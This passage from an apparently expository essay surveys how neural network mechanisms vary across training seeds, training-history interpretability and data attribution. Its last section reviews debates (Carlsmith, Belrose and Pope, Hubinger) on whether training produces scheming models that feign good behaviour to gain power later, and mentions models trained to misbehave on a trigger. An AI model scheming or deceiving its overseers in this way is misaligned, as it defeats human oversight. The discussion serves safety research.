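The networks had one to three layers and different strengths of weight decay, and the researchers trained each design with five sets of initial weights and three orders of the data. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. They were then tested on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis but faulty nesting. Of the 270 networks, 66 answered true every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered false at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with one layer,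 based their answers almost entirely on the first symbol. Many of the rest fell in between. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, could change a network's score on these strings by more than 90 percentage points.

The team then tried to predict each network's behaviour on the unfamiliar strings from its attention on the familiar ones. An attention layer has several heads, each of which gives a weight to every earlier symbol in the input. Some heads separated the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

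No one-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with one rejected most of the faulty strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the faulty strings had such a head. In a second experiment, 79 transformers learned to turn English sentences into questions from training data that fit both a rule based on word order and a rule based on grammar. Of the networks with a comparable attention pattern, 76% followed the grammatical rule, and 85% of the networks that followed that rule had the pattern.

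An attention head can predict that a network will follow a rule without helping it to do so. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in the parentheses networks to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose heads always favoured the misplaced positions then followed the nesting rule less often, which suggests that these heads helped to carry it out. But most hierarchical heads switched between misplaced and well-placed positions depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more often once their attention was even, so the heads had made them less likely to follow the rule, even though the heads' presence predicted it. On familiar strings, evening out the attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average.

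If we defined a function as a network's answers to familiar strings, most of these 270 networks would count as nearly the same function. Adding the faulty strings separates them, but only a researcher who already suspects the two rules would know which strings to add. The researchers could get a warning from attention patterns without the new strings, but only because they had hundreds of similar networks in which to check what the patterns meant.

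### What recurs in language models

Comparisons of language models are harder to interpret, because the function changes with the seed too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to the next token. The models' predictions became much more alike early in training, then moved apart. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. Some of the differences inside such models must therefore reflect differences in what they compute.

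Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked a simple component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, in Pythia language models of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size. The heads appeared at almost the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens). Their location varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attended to, so the study doesn't show that they played the same part in each model's predictions.

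The largest comparison is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 transformer designs with 2 to 12 layers. They trained most designs 50 times each and the largest, which has 124 million parameters, five times. To compare two runs, they recorded every head's attention weights on 100 prompts, then matched each head in one run with the most similar head in the same layer of the other. The similarity score is 1 when two heads distribute their attention identically.

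Heads in the early and late layers recurred reliably, but those in the middle layers did not. In one eight-layer design, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the middle heads had not simply moved to another layer. Heads varied more in deeper networks and on longer prompts. Weight decay made heads much more stable in the deeper networks with almost no effect on the quality of predictions, so training recipes that produce similarly good predictions can differ in how repeatable their mechanisms are.

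A score of 0.70 probably overstates the similarity of the middle layers. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero, and choosing the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the score further. Several heads in one run may also match the same head in the other.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable across seeds than the heads that feed into it. Different parts can add up to the same sum, which would help explain why the runs predict about equally well. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly reports that four seeds of one model had the same large-scale organisation but differed in the details, for reasons the researchers had not traced.

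### Sampling mechanisms instead of functions

Defenders of the sampling account could respond by replacing functions with mechanisms. The mathematics allows it. P_B and P_SGD are probabilities of regions of parameter space, and nothing requires those regions to be defined by outputs. Let Θ_m be the set of parameter settings that use mechanism m. The share of runs that end with that mechanism is

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(m|S) = \int_{\Theta_m} P_{\text{SGD}}(\theta_{\text{end}}|S)\, d\theta_{\text{end}}$$

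These shares add up to P_SGD(f|S) over all the mechanisms that compute f. The table for "always 1" is a small example of such a distribution, which counts two units as having the same mechanism if they respond alike when b is set to 0. If the test set the weights to 0 instead, all the rows would merge into one, so the distribution is only as meaningful as the rule for deciding when two networks have the same mechanism.

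Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe two extremes that a rule for deciding when networks share a mechanism must avoid. If every difference in the weights counts, each network has its own mechanism. If only the outputs count, all networks with the same outputs have the same mechanism, so the distribution over mechanisms is the same as the distribution over functions.

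Their own rule compares interpretations, which are descriptions of a network's algorithm at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test whether networks A and B share an interpretation, they alter parts of A that earlier analysis found irrelevant to the task, then check whether A's internal signals are more like those of its altered copy or those of B. They repeat the test starting from B. If the networks share an interpretation, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and the final score is near 1. If the altered copy is always the closer match, the score is 0.

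The test succeeded on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. On a task in which language models choose the right name to complete a sentence, the scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different mechanisms in the two families. But the test relied on those studies to identify the irrelevant parts, so nobody could yet run it on thousands of unexamined networks.

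A similarity score is also not enough to define a distribution, because it doesn't sort networks into separate groups. Suppose two heads count as the same when their score is at least 0.9. Heads X and Z can each score 0.94 with head Y but only 0.77 with each other, so both are the same as Y but not the same as each other. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit (the part of a network that performs a task) can fit several interpretations, and one interpretation can fit several circuits. If a network belonged to several categories at once, the probabilities of the categories would add up to more than 1.

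Researchers could still count simpler features. The cut-offs Zhong and colleagues set for their two measurements would give the share of circular networks that are Pizzas at each level of attention. Li and colleagues could report the share of runs with a hierarchical head, and Trott could report the share in which a particular head forms in a particular layer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have already estimated a distribution over an internal feature. They trained hundreds of networks from random seeds, picked random units and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most strongly. The distributions for constant and ordinary attention were much closer to each other than to that of a network without attention. But these distributions are over units, not networks, so they would be the same whether half the networks consisted entirely of one type of unit and half of another, or every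 network contained equal numbers of both.

Finding rare mechanisms takes many more runs than most studies have. A study with nine seeds has a 39% chance of missing a mechanism that occurs in one run out of ten, and a study with 50 has about a 61% chance of missing one that occurs in one run out of a hundred. Combinations of features are even harder to measure because they rarely repeat, which is also why the 2021 experiments could use only 100 test images. Twenty independent features, each present in half of all runs, have about a million possible combinations, so 50 runs would almost certainly not produce the same one twice. Studies of this size can estimate the frequency of a single feature but not of a whole mechanism.

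### The network at hand

Suppose someone solved all these problems and established that 70% of runs on modular addition produce Clocks and 30% produce Pizzas. An engineer with one trained network would still have to measure that network to find out which algorithm it uses, and once the measurements were clear, the 70% would no longer matter. Likewise, the table gives each row for "always 1" a probability of about a quarter, but someone who can see that a unit's weights are both 1 knows what will happen when b is set to 0.

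*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the standard for such an explanation precise. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A statement about how often mechanisms occur across runs has no intermediate steps to compare with a particular network's activations, so it can't meet this standard, however accurate it is.

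Trott distinguishes research that describes one model from research that seeks generalisations about many, and thinks most work on mechanisms is of the second kind. A distribution over mechanisms would suit that work well. It could also save effort on a single model. For example, a researcher looking for the head that attends to the previous token in a new 14-million-parameter Pythia model would start with layers 3 and 4. But the least predictable parts may matter most. Bali and colleagues found that, within the deeper layers, removing an unstable head tended to damage predictions more than removing a stable one, although the correlations were small and noisy.

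## The history of a single run

Examining a trained network can reveal which mechanism it uses, but not why training produced that mechanism. Gradient descent repeatedly changes one network instead of filtering many, so the natural place to look for the reason is the history of the run. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues for this approach in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). Her essay opens with the long-held European belief that a bird felt honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick, which lasted until Darwin's work on parasitic birds suggested that the cuckoo had tricked it. People couldn't tell which explanation was right by watching the bird feed the chick, because both were consistent with what they saw.

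Saphra thinks researchers who study only finished networks are in the same position. A pattern that looks purposeful may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a by-product that never had a function. In some language models, for example, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical tree have similar internal representations. The model may be tracking grammar, but the similarity could also arise because words like "football" and "match" often occur together. The order of learning offers further evidence. Models learn long-range dependencies more easily when they can build them from short phrases they already know, as one would expect if they track grammar.

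In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that small events early in training can send a model in a direction from which it never recovers. She also says that some early events she expected to matter did not.

Biderman, Saphra and colleagues object to treating each seed's details as noise by default, but they don't think every detail of a run deserves an explanation. They argue that if different neurons do the same job in different runs, a claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 describes an implementation detail, and a theory should describe what stays the same across runs. They want researchers to choose deliberately which differences to ignore. On this view, one run's history is most worth knowing when different seeds lead to differences that matter, such as different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

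### Neurons left over from early training

Image classifiers often contain class-selective neurons, which respond mostly to one class, such as cats. They look like an obvious part of how the network recognises cats. But in the early and middle layers, researchers found that they could silence these neurons with little effect on accuracy. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks develop them at all. They trained a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and measured each neuron's selectivity:

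$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the neuron's average response to the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

Selectivity jumped in every part of the network during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it fell over the next few epochs to a lower, stable level. It stayed high in the last layers, which must produce the classification. Silencing selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more harm in the first epochs than later, but silencing random neurons was more harmful throughout.

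The team then added a term to the training loss that penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout the run, but when the same penalty began after one to five epochs, the networks did almost as well as those without it. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are remnants of a short period when the network needed them. They suspect that the network is nearly linear at that stage, so later layers can use class information from the early layers as a crude shortcut. They have not shown how this helps training later on.

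Some of their results make the conclusion less certain. When the team removed the penalty after the first few epochs, networks recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs, so a lack of early selectivity may delay learning more than it prevents it. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs didn't help. Both the penalty and the reward also made the early predictions favour some classes too much. Perhaps any strong interference in the first epoch would do damage. An equally strong penalty on some unrelated property would test this.

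In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra says that preventing selective neurons from developing improves performance. That can be true only of mild suppression. Earlier work by Leavitt and Morcos found that moderate penalties on selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped, but stronger ones hurt performance. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the weakest penalty made almost no difference, regardless of when it began.

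### Fine-tuning runs in separate basins

History matters more when runs that start almost identically end up behaving differently. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT, continuing its training on a narrower task. In the main task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began from the same pretrained parameters, and the random seed determined only the order of the data and the initial weights of a small output layer.

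The networks did similarly well on ordinary test sentences but differed on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't follow from "The dog scared the cat", although the two share their main words. Some networks relied on this overlap and classified the first sentence as following from the second.

Juneja and colleagues then compared pairs of networks by averaging their parameters in different proportions and measuring the loss L at each mixture. The barrier between networks θ₁ and θ₂ is the most by which the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses:

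$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and their equal mixture has a loss of 0.6, the barrier is at least 0.2. Barriers were low among networks that relied on word overlap and among networks that didn't, but high between the two groups. The researchers sorted the networks into clusters using a related measure, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. One cluster used rules of thumb based on sentence structure, while the other treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. The clustering used only the loss on ordinary validation sentences, yet it predicted the scores on the special sentences.

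In *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra, one of the researchers, recalls worrying that the clusters were two stages of the same development, and that the word-overlap networks would reach the other cluster with more training. To check, the team looked at saved checkpoints from runs on a paraphrase task, where word overlap also misled some networks. Networks near the centre of either cluster moved further in as training went on, but some near the edge of the worse cluster drifted towards the better one. So a run's early position predicted its final strategy only if it was deep inside a cluster.

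A barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't by itself trap a run, because gradient descent doesn't follow straight lines. Curved paths of low loss generally connect trained networks. The evidence for trapping therefore comes from the checkpoints, and it covers only the length of training the team used. Image classifiers also seem to branch less. Most studies find that their runs end in the same basin after accounting for hidden units that have swapped places. The team could not find such swaps in its BERT networks.

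Juneja and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a pretrained model favours each basin. This would show how often runs enter each basin, which is the kind of distribution over outcomes that the sampling account describes. The checkpoints of a single run show roughly when that run became committed to a basin.

### Two questions about one training example

Suppose a network has a single parameter w, which starts at 0. One training example pulls w towards 1 and another pulls it towards −1. Each step uses one example and moves w halfway to that example's target, and the run ends after one pass. The only random choice is the order of the examples.

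| Order of the examples | Final w | Final w without the +1 example | Effect of the +1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, then −1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1, then +1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The effect of the +1 example depends on whether we are asking about the training procedure or one trained network. Over all runs, the example raises the average final value by 0.5, from −0.5 to 0, and it also creates a spread, since without it every run ends at −0.5. In a single run, it raises the final value by either 0.25 or 0.75.

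The contrast is sharper if the network's answer is the sign of w. Including the example raises the share of runs that answer "positive" from zero to a half. It changes the answer only in runs where it comes last, since runs where it comes before the −1 example answer "negative" with or without it.

The example had less effect when it came early because the next step halved its effect. Late examples tend to have more influence on a finished model for a similar reason, though real training is less regular. According to Biderman and colleagues, the first experiments testing whether language models memorise late data better found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods found one. Other work found that models absorb new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training.

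### How an example changes the spread of runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes each training run as one sample from a distribution over final parameters. The sampling account starts from the same idea, but the paper doesn't need to assume that the distribution is a Bayesian posterior. It defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions that result from training with and without it. This difference can be a change in the average, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other.

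In an artificial task, the team trained networks to fit a curve through numbered points. Removing point 30 shifted the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other point. Removing point 31 shifted the average only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. Point 31 was the most influential by the Wasserstein measure, which a comparison of averages alone would have missed.

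The measures also disagreed on real data. The team ranked random subsets of the training data by influence and compared the top 10% of each list. The lists based on the average and on the Wasserstein distance shared 54% of their entries on MNIST and 47% on a task of predicting concrete strength. The lists based on the average and on the variance shared 11% on MNIST and 8% on the concrete task. Two unrelated lists would share about 10% by chance, so knowing which data shift the average prediction gave almost no information about which data make runs disagree. Part of the mismatch may arise because variances are hard to estimate from a limited number of runs.

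Measuring these effects directly means retraining many times without each example. Unrolled differentiation avoids this by calculating how the final parameters respond when the example counts for slightly less. When each batch is a single example, the calculation follows a simple rule:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\, g_t$$

Here r_t is the effect so far of removing the example, η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and H_t is the curvature of the loss at step t. If step t uses the example, g_t is the gradient of the example's loss; otherwise it is zero. In the one-parameter network, η is 0.5 and the curvature is 1. If the +1 example comes first, its gradient is −1, so r becomes −0.5, and the next step halves this to −0.25. Adding this to the final value of −0.25 gives −0.5, which matches the table. The result is exact only because this case is so simple; in a real network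 it is an approximation that works best for small changes to the data. Repeating the calculation over many seeds gives a predicted distribution without retraining on the reduced data.

Influence functions take less computation than unrolled differentiation because they use only the curvature and the example's gradient at the end of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, with a shrinking learning rate and other conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to the same answer as influence functions when a run settles in a valley of the loss, except in directions where the valley floor is flat. In those directions, the answer may still depend on the run's path. On the concrete task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. So once a run has settled, much of its history no longer affects how it responds to a small change in the data. But unrolled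 differentiation could predict changes in variance, which none of the less compute-intensive methods the team tested could do.

Earlier researchers had concluded that such methods can't predict the effect of removing a single example. On the concrete task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the predictions and individual retrained networks, but the correlation approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. Removing one example has a real effect, but it is tiny compared with the variation between seeds.

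### How an example changed one run

The same variation between seeds limits anyone who wants to explain a particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction f̂ about the output f of a newly trained model into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the gap between its prediction and the average outcome, but not the variance over seeds. In the one-parameter network, the best prediction when the order of the data is unknown is 0, with an average squared error of 0.0625. Fixing the order removes that error. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix every random choice, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, and ask how that run would have ended with different data.

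Their method, MAGIC, calculates the effect of each example's weight on the final output by working backwards through training. It first calculates how the output depends on the final parameters, then goes back one step at a time. At each step it calculates how much each example in the batch contributed and how the output depends on the parameters before that step. In the one-parameter network with the +1 example first, changing w after the first step changes its final value by half as much. The +1 example moved w by 0.5 at that step, so its effect on the final value is 0.25. A single backward pass covers every training example for one chosen output, whereas the forward rule follows one example, or one group of examples, at a time.

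Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the method keeps a few and recalculates the others. In practice, one backward pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each new output needs another pass.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the actual loss on test examples with the predicted loss. For a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Those methods estimate average behaviour over seeds, so part of the gap may be because the test used a single run. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as more data was removed,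 and were noticeably worse at 20%.

If a single-run method were perfect, averaging its answers over many seeds would also give the distributional answer. But we can't work backward from the distributional answer to a single run. In the one-parameter network, for example, we can't work out what happened in either order from the average effect of 0.5.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a slight change in the weight given to an example must not abruptly change the outcome's sensitivity. Standard training often isn't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to modify it. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't assess the data used in those steps. This may be a serious gap for anyone studying how runs branch, because the early steps may determine which basin a run ends up in. A small change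 to the data could move a run near the boundary between two basins into the other one, and an estimate based on slight changes would not predict such a jump.

### What recurs in development

Much of the sequence of events in a training run seems to recur when the run is repeated, so the history of one run may help explain other networks. Trott's previous-token heads, for example, appeared at about the same step in every run, though often in different layers.

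*Embryology of a Language Model* followed a two-layer transformer with three million parameters through training, from four seeds. For each token in its context, the researchers slightly disturbed the weights of one attention head and measured how the loss on that token varied together with the overall loss. Doing this for all sixteen heads gave sixteen numbers per token. They then used UMAP, a standard program, to plot tokens with similar numbers near each other, and made these plots at four points in training.

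In all four runs, the tokens formed a long, thin shape, with the same kinds of token in roughly the same places. In the most closely studied run, the shape thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500 as one group of tokens moved to one side. The model can predict these tokens by detecting that a phrase from earlier in the text is repeating. Each run developed attention heads for this task, but not the same ones.

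By the end of every run, spaces that followed many other spaces formed a "fin" sticking out from the main shape, which suggests that the models had learned to tell long runs of spaces apart. In seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4, a cluster of these tokens broke away from the main shape during training and later rejoined it. The researchers don't know why the seeds differed, and they studied only seed 1 in detail.

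The cluster may also have separated briefly in the other runs. The researchers compared all four seeds at the same steps, but the stages of development began at slightly different times, so a short separation could have fallen between two plots. UMAP can also distort distances. If the difference is real, runs can reach a similar structure by different routes, and we could not tell from the finished structure which route a particular run took.

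### What needs no history

*Interpretability Creationism* concedes that some claims can be established without knowing the history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before anyone knew about evolution. Similarly, researchers can establish from the finished network alone that a neuron responds to a particular property.

Explaining how a released model produces a certain mistake does not require the history either, since the final parameters fix the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers silenced selective neurons in finished networks and learned that the networks can do without those in the early and middle layers. The training history then helped to explain why the neurons were there.

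Saphra replies in the Quanta Magazine interview that experiments on finished networks can mislead. If silencing a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may store something about French, or it may interact strongly with many other parts of the network. The training history can help, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. But the two could also appear together by coincidence, or because a third change caused both.

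A complete history of a run can also fail to explain its result. In principle, engineers can record every parameter and gradient, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, attribute the difficulty of understanding training to its complexity, since nothing about the process is hidden. Nearly every step changes the parameters and is in one sense a cause of the final network, but a full list of steps wouldn't show which ones made the network rely on word overlap.

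Simon and colleagues also study training as a process over time, but they want a theory of coarse statistics and average behaviour. They compare it to the mechanics of gases and fluids, which describes summary quantities instead of the motion of every particle. Like Biderman and colleagues, they think researchers have to choose the right level of detail, but in their view a good theory should leave out most of the details of a single run.

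### Which interventions would settle it

Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions, and the strongest historical evidence comes from experiments that change a run in progress. Biderman and colleagues describe one such experiment, by Chen and others, on language models that fill in missing words. An internal structure resembling grammar formed suddenly, and the models' grammatical abilities improved soon afterwards. The researchers then changed the point in training at which the structure formed, which confirmed that the structure led to the improvement.

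To show that a structure is vestigial, one needs to silence it in the finished network, suppress it at the stage when it supposedly mattered, and suppress it later. Ranadive and colleagues did all three, but they did not run a control that penalized something unrelated to selectivity.

Testing a claim that a run became trapped requires a different experiment. Engineers could take the parameters saved at step t, continue training many times with new data orders, and measure the share p_t of continuations that end in the same basin as the original run. Suppose p_t is 60% at the start and after 100 steps, but 98% after 200. Then the run probably became committed to its basin between steps 100 and 200. If p_t is already 98% at the start, the initial parameters determined the basin and the data order hardly mattered.

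This experiment would also connect a run's history to the distribution over runs, because the share at step 0, averaged over all starting points, equals the share of all runs that end in that basin. The share doesn't change from one checkpoint to the next when averaged over possible continuations, so a large jump in one run reflects something particular to that run. For the perceptron rule in the 27-setting example, the whole jump happens when the starting parameters are drawn.

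An engineer would then need single-run attribution to find the examples responsible for a jump. They could delete the suspected examples from the steps where the share rose, keep the seed and everything else fixed, and check whether the run still ends in the same basin. MAGIC could suggest candidates if training is smooth enough at that point, but only the rerun would confirm them.

These experiments need checkpoints from throughout the run and enough computing power to repeat parts of it. Both are feasible for networks the size of BERT. According to Saphra, even companies that give researchers some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model.

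## Forecasting the goals of a model not yet trained

Rerunning part of a training run can show when a model became committed to a behaviour, but a model that hasn't been trained yet has no checkpoints or weights to examine. A forecast about it has to rest on what training usually produces. The best-known forecast of this kind in AI safety is about scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. According to the counting argument, most of the possible models that do well in training are schemers, so training will probably produce one.

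### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument for models that pursue goals and know they are in training. He compares the ones that would earn high reward, the score that training pushes up. In outline:

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If engineers reward it for collecting gold coins, it must value the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
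2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A model that values paperclips or staples has a reason to do well in training if this helps it gain power later.
3. So more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming works as a strategy. Carlsmith isn't sure it does, because training may keep changing a model's goals no matter how well the model performs.

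The argument also compares finished models and ignores how gradient descent would build them. Carlsmith points out that if training gives the same results as drawing random parameters until a network performs well, as in the sampling account, it doesn't matter that real training proceeds in small steps. In evolution, small steps probably matter a great deal and may be why animals don't have wheels. Carlsmith treats the experiments by Mingard and colleagues as weak evidence that the path of training doesn't matter, but he guesses that it does. He also notes that runs with different seeds often generalise differently, but that this doesn't settle the question because random draws would differ too.

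Carlsmith calls the version above the strict counting argument, and doesn't accept step 4 as it stands because the argument treats every individual model as equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he eats. Training can also outweigh a very large ratio. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, a figure Carlsmith made up for illustration. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset the ratio, and a large run may have a million steps.

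Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which holds that because many different goals lead to scheming, it is a serious possibility unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. Considering all the arguments, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks.

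### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning implies neural networks can't generalise. As in the memorisation puzzle, the great majority of functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. Virtually all the functions that fit those sums get most other sums wrong, yet networks trained on this task generalise.

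Ordinary training could have found functions that generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. These networks were usually close in parameter space to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we list the possibilities. They cite Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random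 inside the circle. Just as the question has no answer until we specify how to draw the chord, "a random model that earns high reward" is incomplete until we specify how to draw the model. In the sampling account, we draw the parameters from the initial distribution and keep those that fit.

The parallel refutes the strict argument, at least if the argument counts functions, but it doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's own estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of arising spontaneously. In his reply, Carlsmith returned to Bob, who also went golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues failed to predict how Bob would spend his leisure time, but that failure is little help in predicting where he will eat. To show that scheming is improbable, one would need to identify a property that generalising networks have and schemers lack.

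Good performance on new examples does not distinguish a schemer from an honest model. A schemer would also do well on test data that resembles its training data, because it performs well whenever it expects this to help it gain power. In the 2021 experiments, a function was its set of answers to test inputs, so a schemer and an honest model that gave the same answers would count as the same function.

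Belrose and Pope suggest two properties of neural networks that might make scheming unlikely. Networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Both are reasonable guesses, but the evidence for smoothness comes mainly from small or untrained networks, and language models already reason in many steps by writing text. Engineers have also trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, so these models can learn abrupt changes of this kind.

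### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier version of the argument Carlsmith discusses, agreed that nobody should count functions. He said in the comments under the post that in his own arguments he counts the ways of implementing a function, such as parameter settings or programs. He gave the example of points on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless functions memorise the points and behave differently elsewhere. But many programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for extra code that does nothing.

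Suppose a 1,000-bit program is filled with random bits, and that computing the line requires particular values for 20 of the bits, while computing each memorising function requires particular values for 100. The line then has probability 2^−20 and each memorising function 2^−100. Even if there are 2^50 memorising functions, their total probability is only 2^−50, about a billion times less than the line's. The same effect favours simple functions in random networks.

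For a network, the sampling account turns the count into the odds

$$\frac{P_B(\text{schemer}\,|\,S)}{P_B(\text{non-schemer}\,|\,S)} = \frac{N_s}{N_n} \times \frac{\bar P_s}{\bar P_n}$$

where N_s and N_n are the numbers of schemer and non-schemer functions that fit the training data S, and P̄_s and P̄_n are the average prior probabilities of a function in each group. The strict argument uses only the first ratio. With Carlsmith's illustrative 2^100, or about 10^30, the odds would still be 1,000 to 1 against scheming if the average schemer function were 10^33 times less probable than the average non-schemer. Gaps of this size are plausible. In the networks with seven binary inputs, the simplest functions were an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average one even where the bias was weak. The odds could equally go the other way.

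Hubinger's reply therefore preserves the form of the counting argument, but someone still has to show that schemers occupy more of the parameter space. Steven Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that they might, because a specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that fixes it as helpfulness, and random values can fill in the goal. On this view, the counting argument and the argument from simplicity are the same.

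Let k be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and m the number of extra bits that scheming needs, for example to decide when to hide. If a schemer's goal takes no bits to specify, the odds in favour of scheming are about 2^(k−m) to 1. They are 2^100 to 1 in favour if k = 300 and m = 200, and 2^100 to 1 against if the two values are swapped. Neither Carlsmith nor Byrnes has measured k or m, but Carlsmith expects k to be modest because schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a schemer saves only the bits that make one of these concepts the goal. Byrnes expects m to be small because a powerful model can already plan and deceive.

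*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a related argument using singular learning theory, the mathematics behind some measures of a network's effective complexity. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that satisfies the developers on most training inputs may use fewer effective parameters than the values themselves, and training could settle on it instead. This is a reason to expect unintended behaviour, though not necessarily a plan to gain power.

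Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal. In their view, a goal is a summary of many learned habits, so it can't be changed from paperclips to staples while the rest of the network stays the same. If they are right, k and m have no clear meaning, and counting goals is not a way to count networks. Carlsmith answers that people plainly represent some goals explicitly, such as getting to New York, and that a model that plans as well as people do could too.

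### Volumes that nobody has measured

A critic in the same discussion suggested that the prior should be the Gaussian process that describes wide networks. Hubinger welcomed the idea but said it is hard to connect such low-level mathematics to a property like deception. The critic knew of no published argument for scheming that makes this connection.

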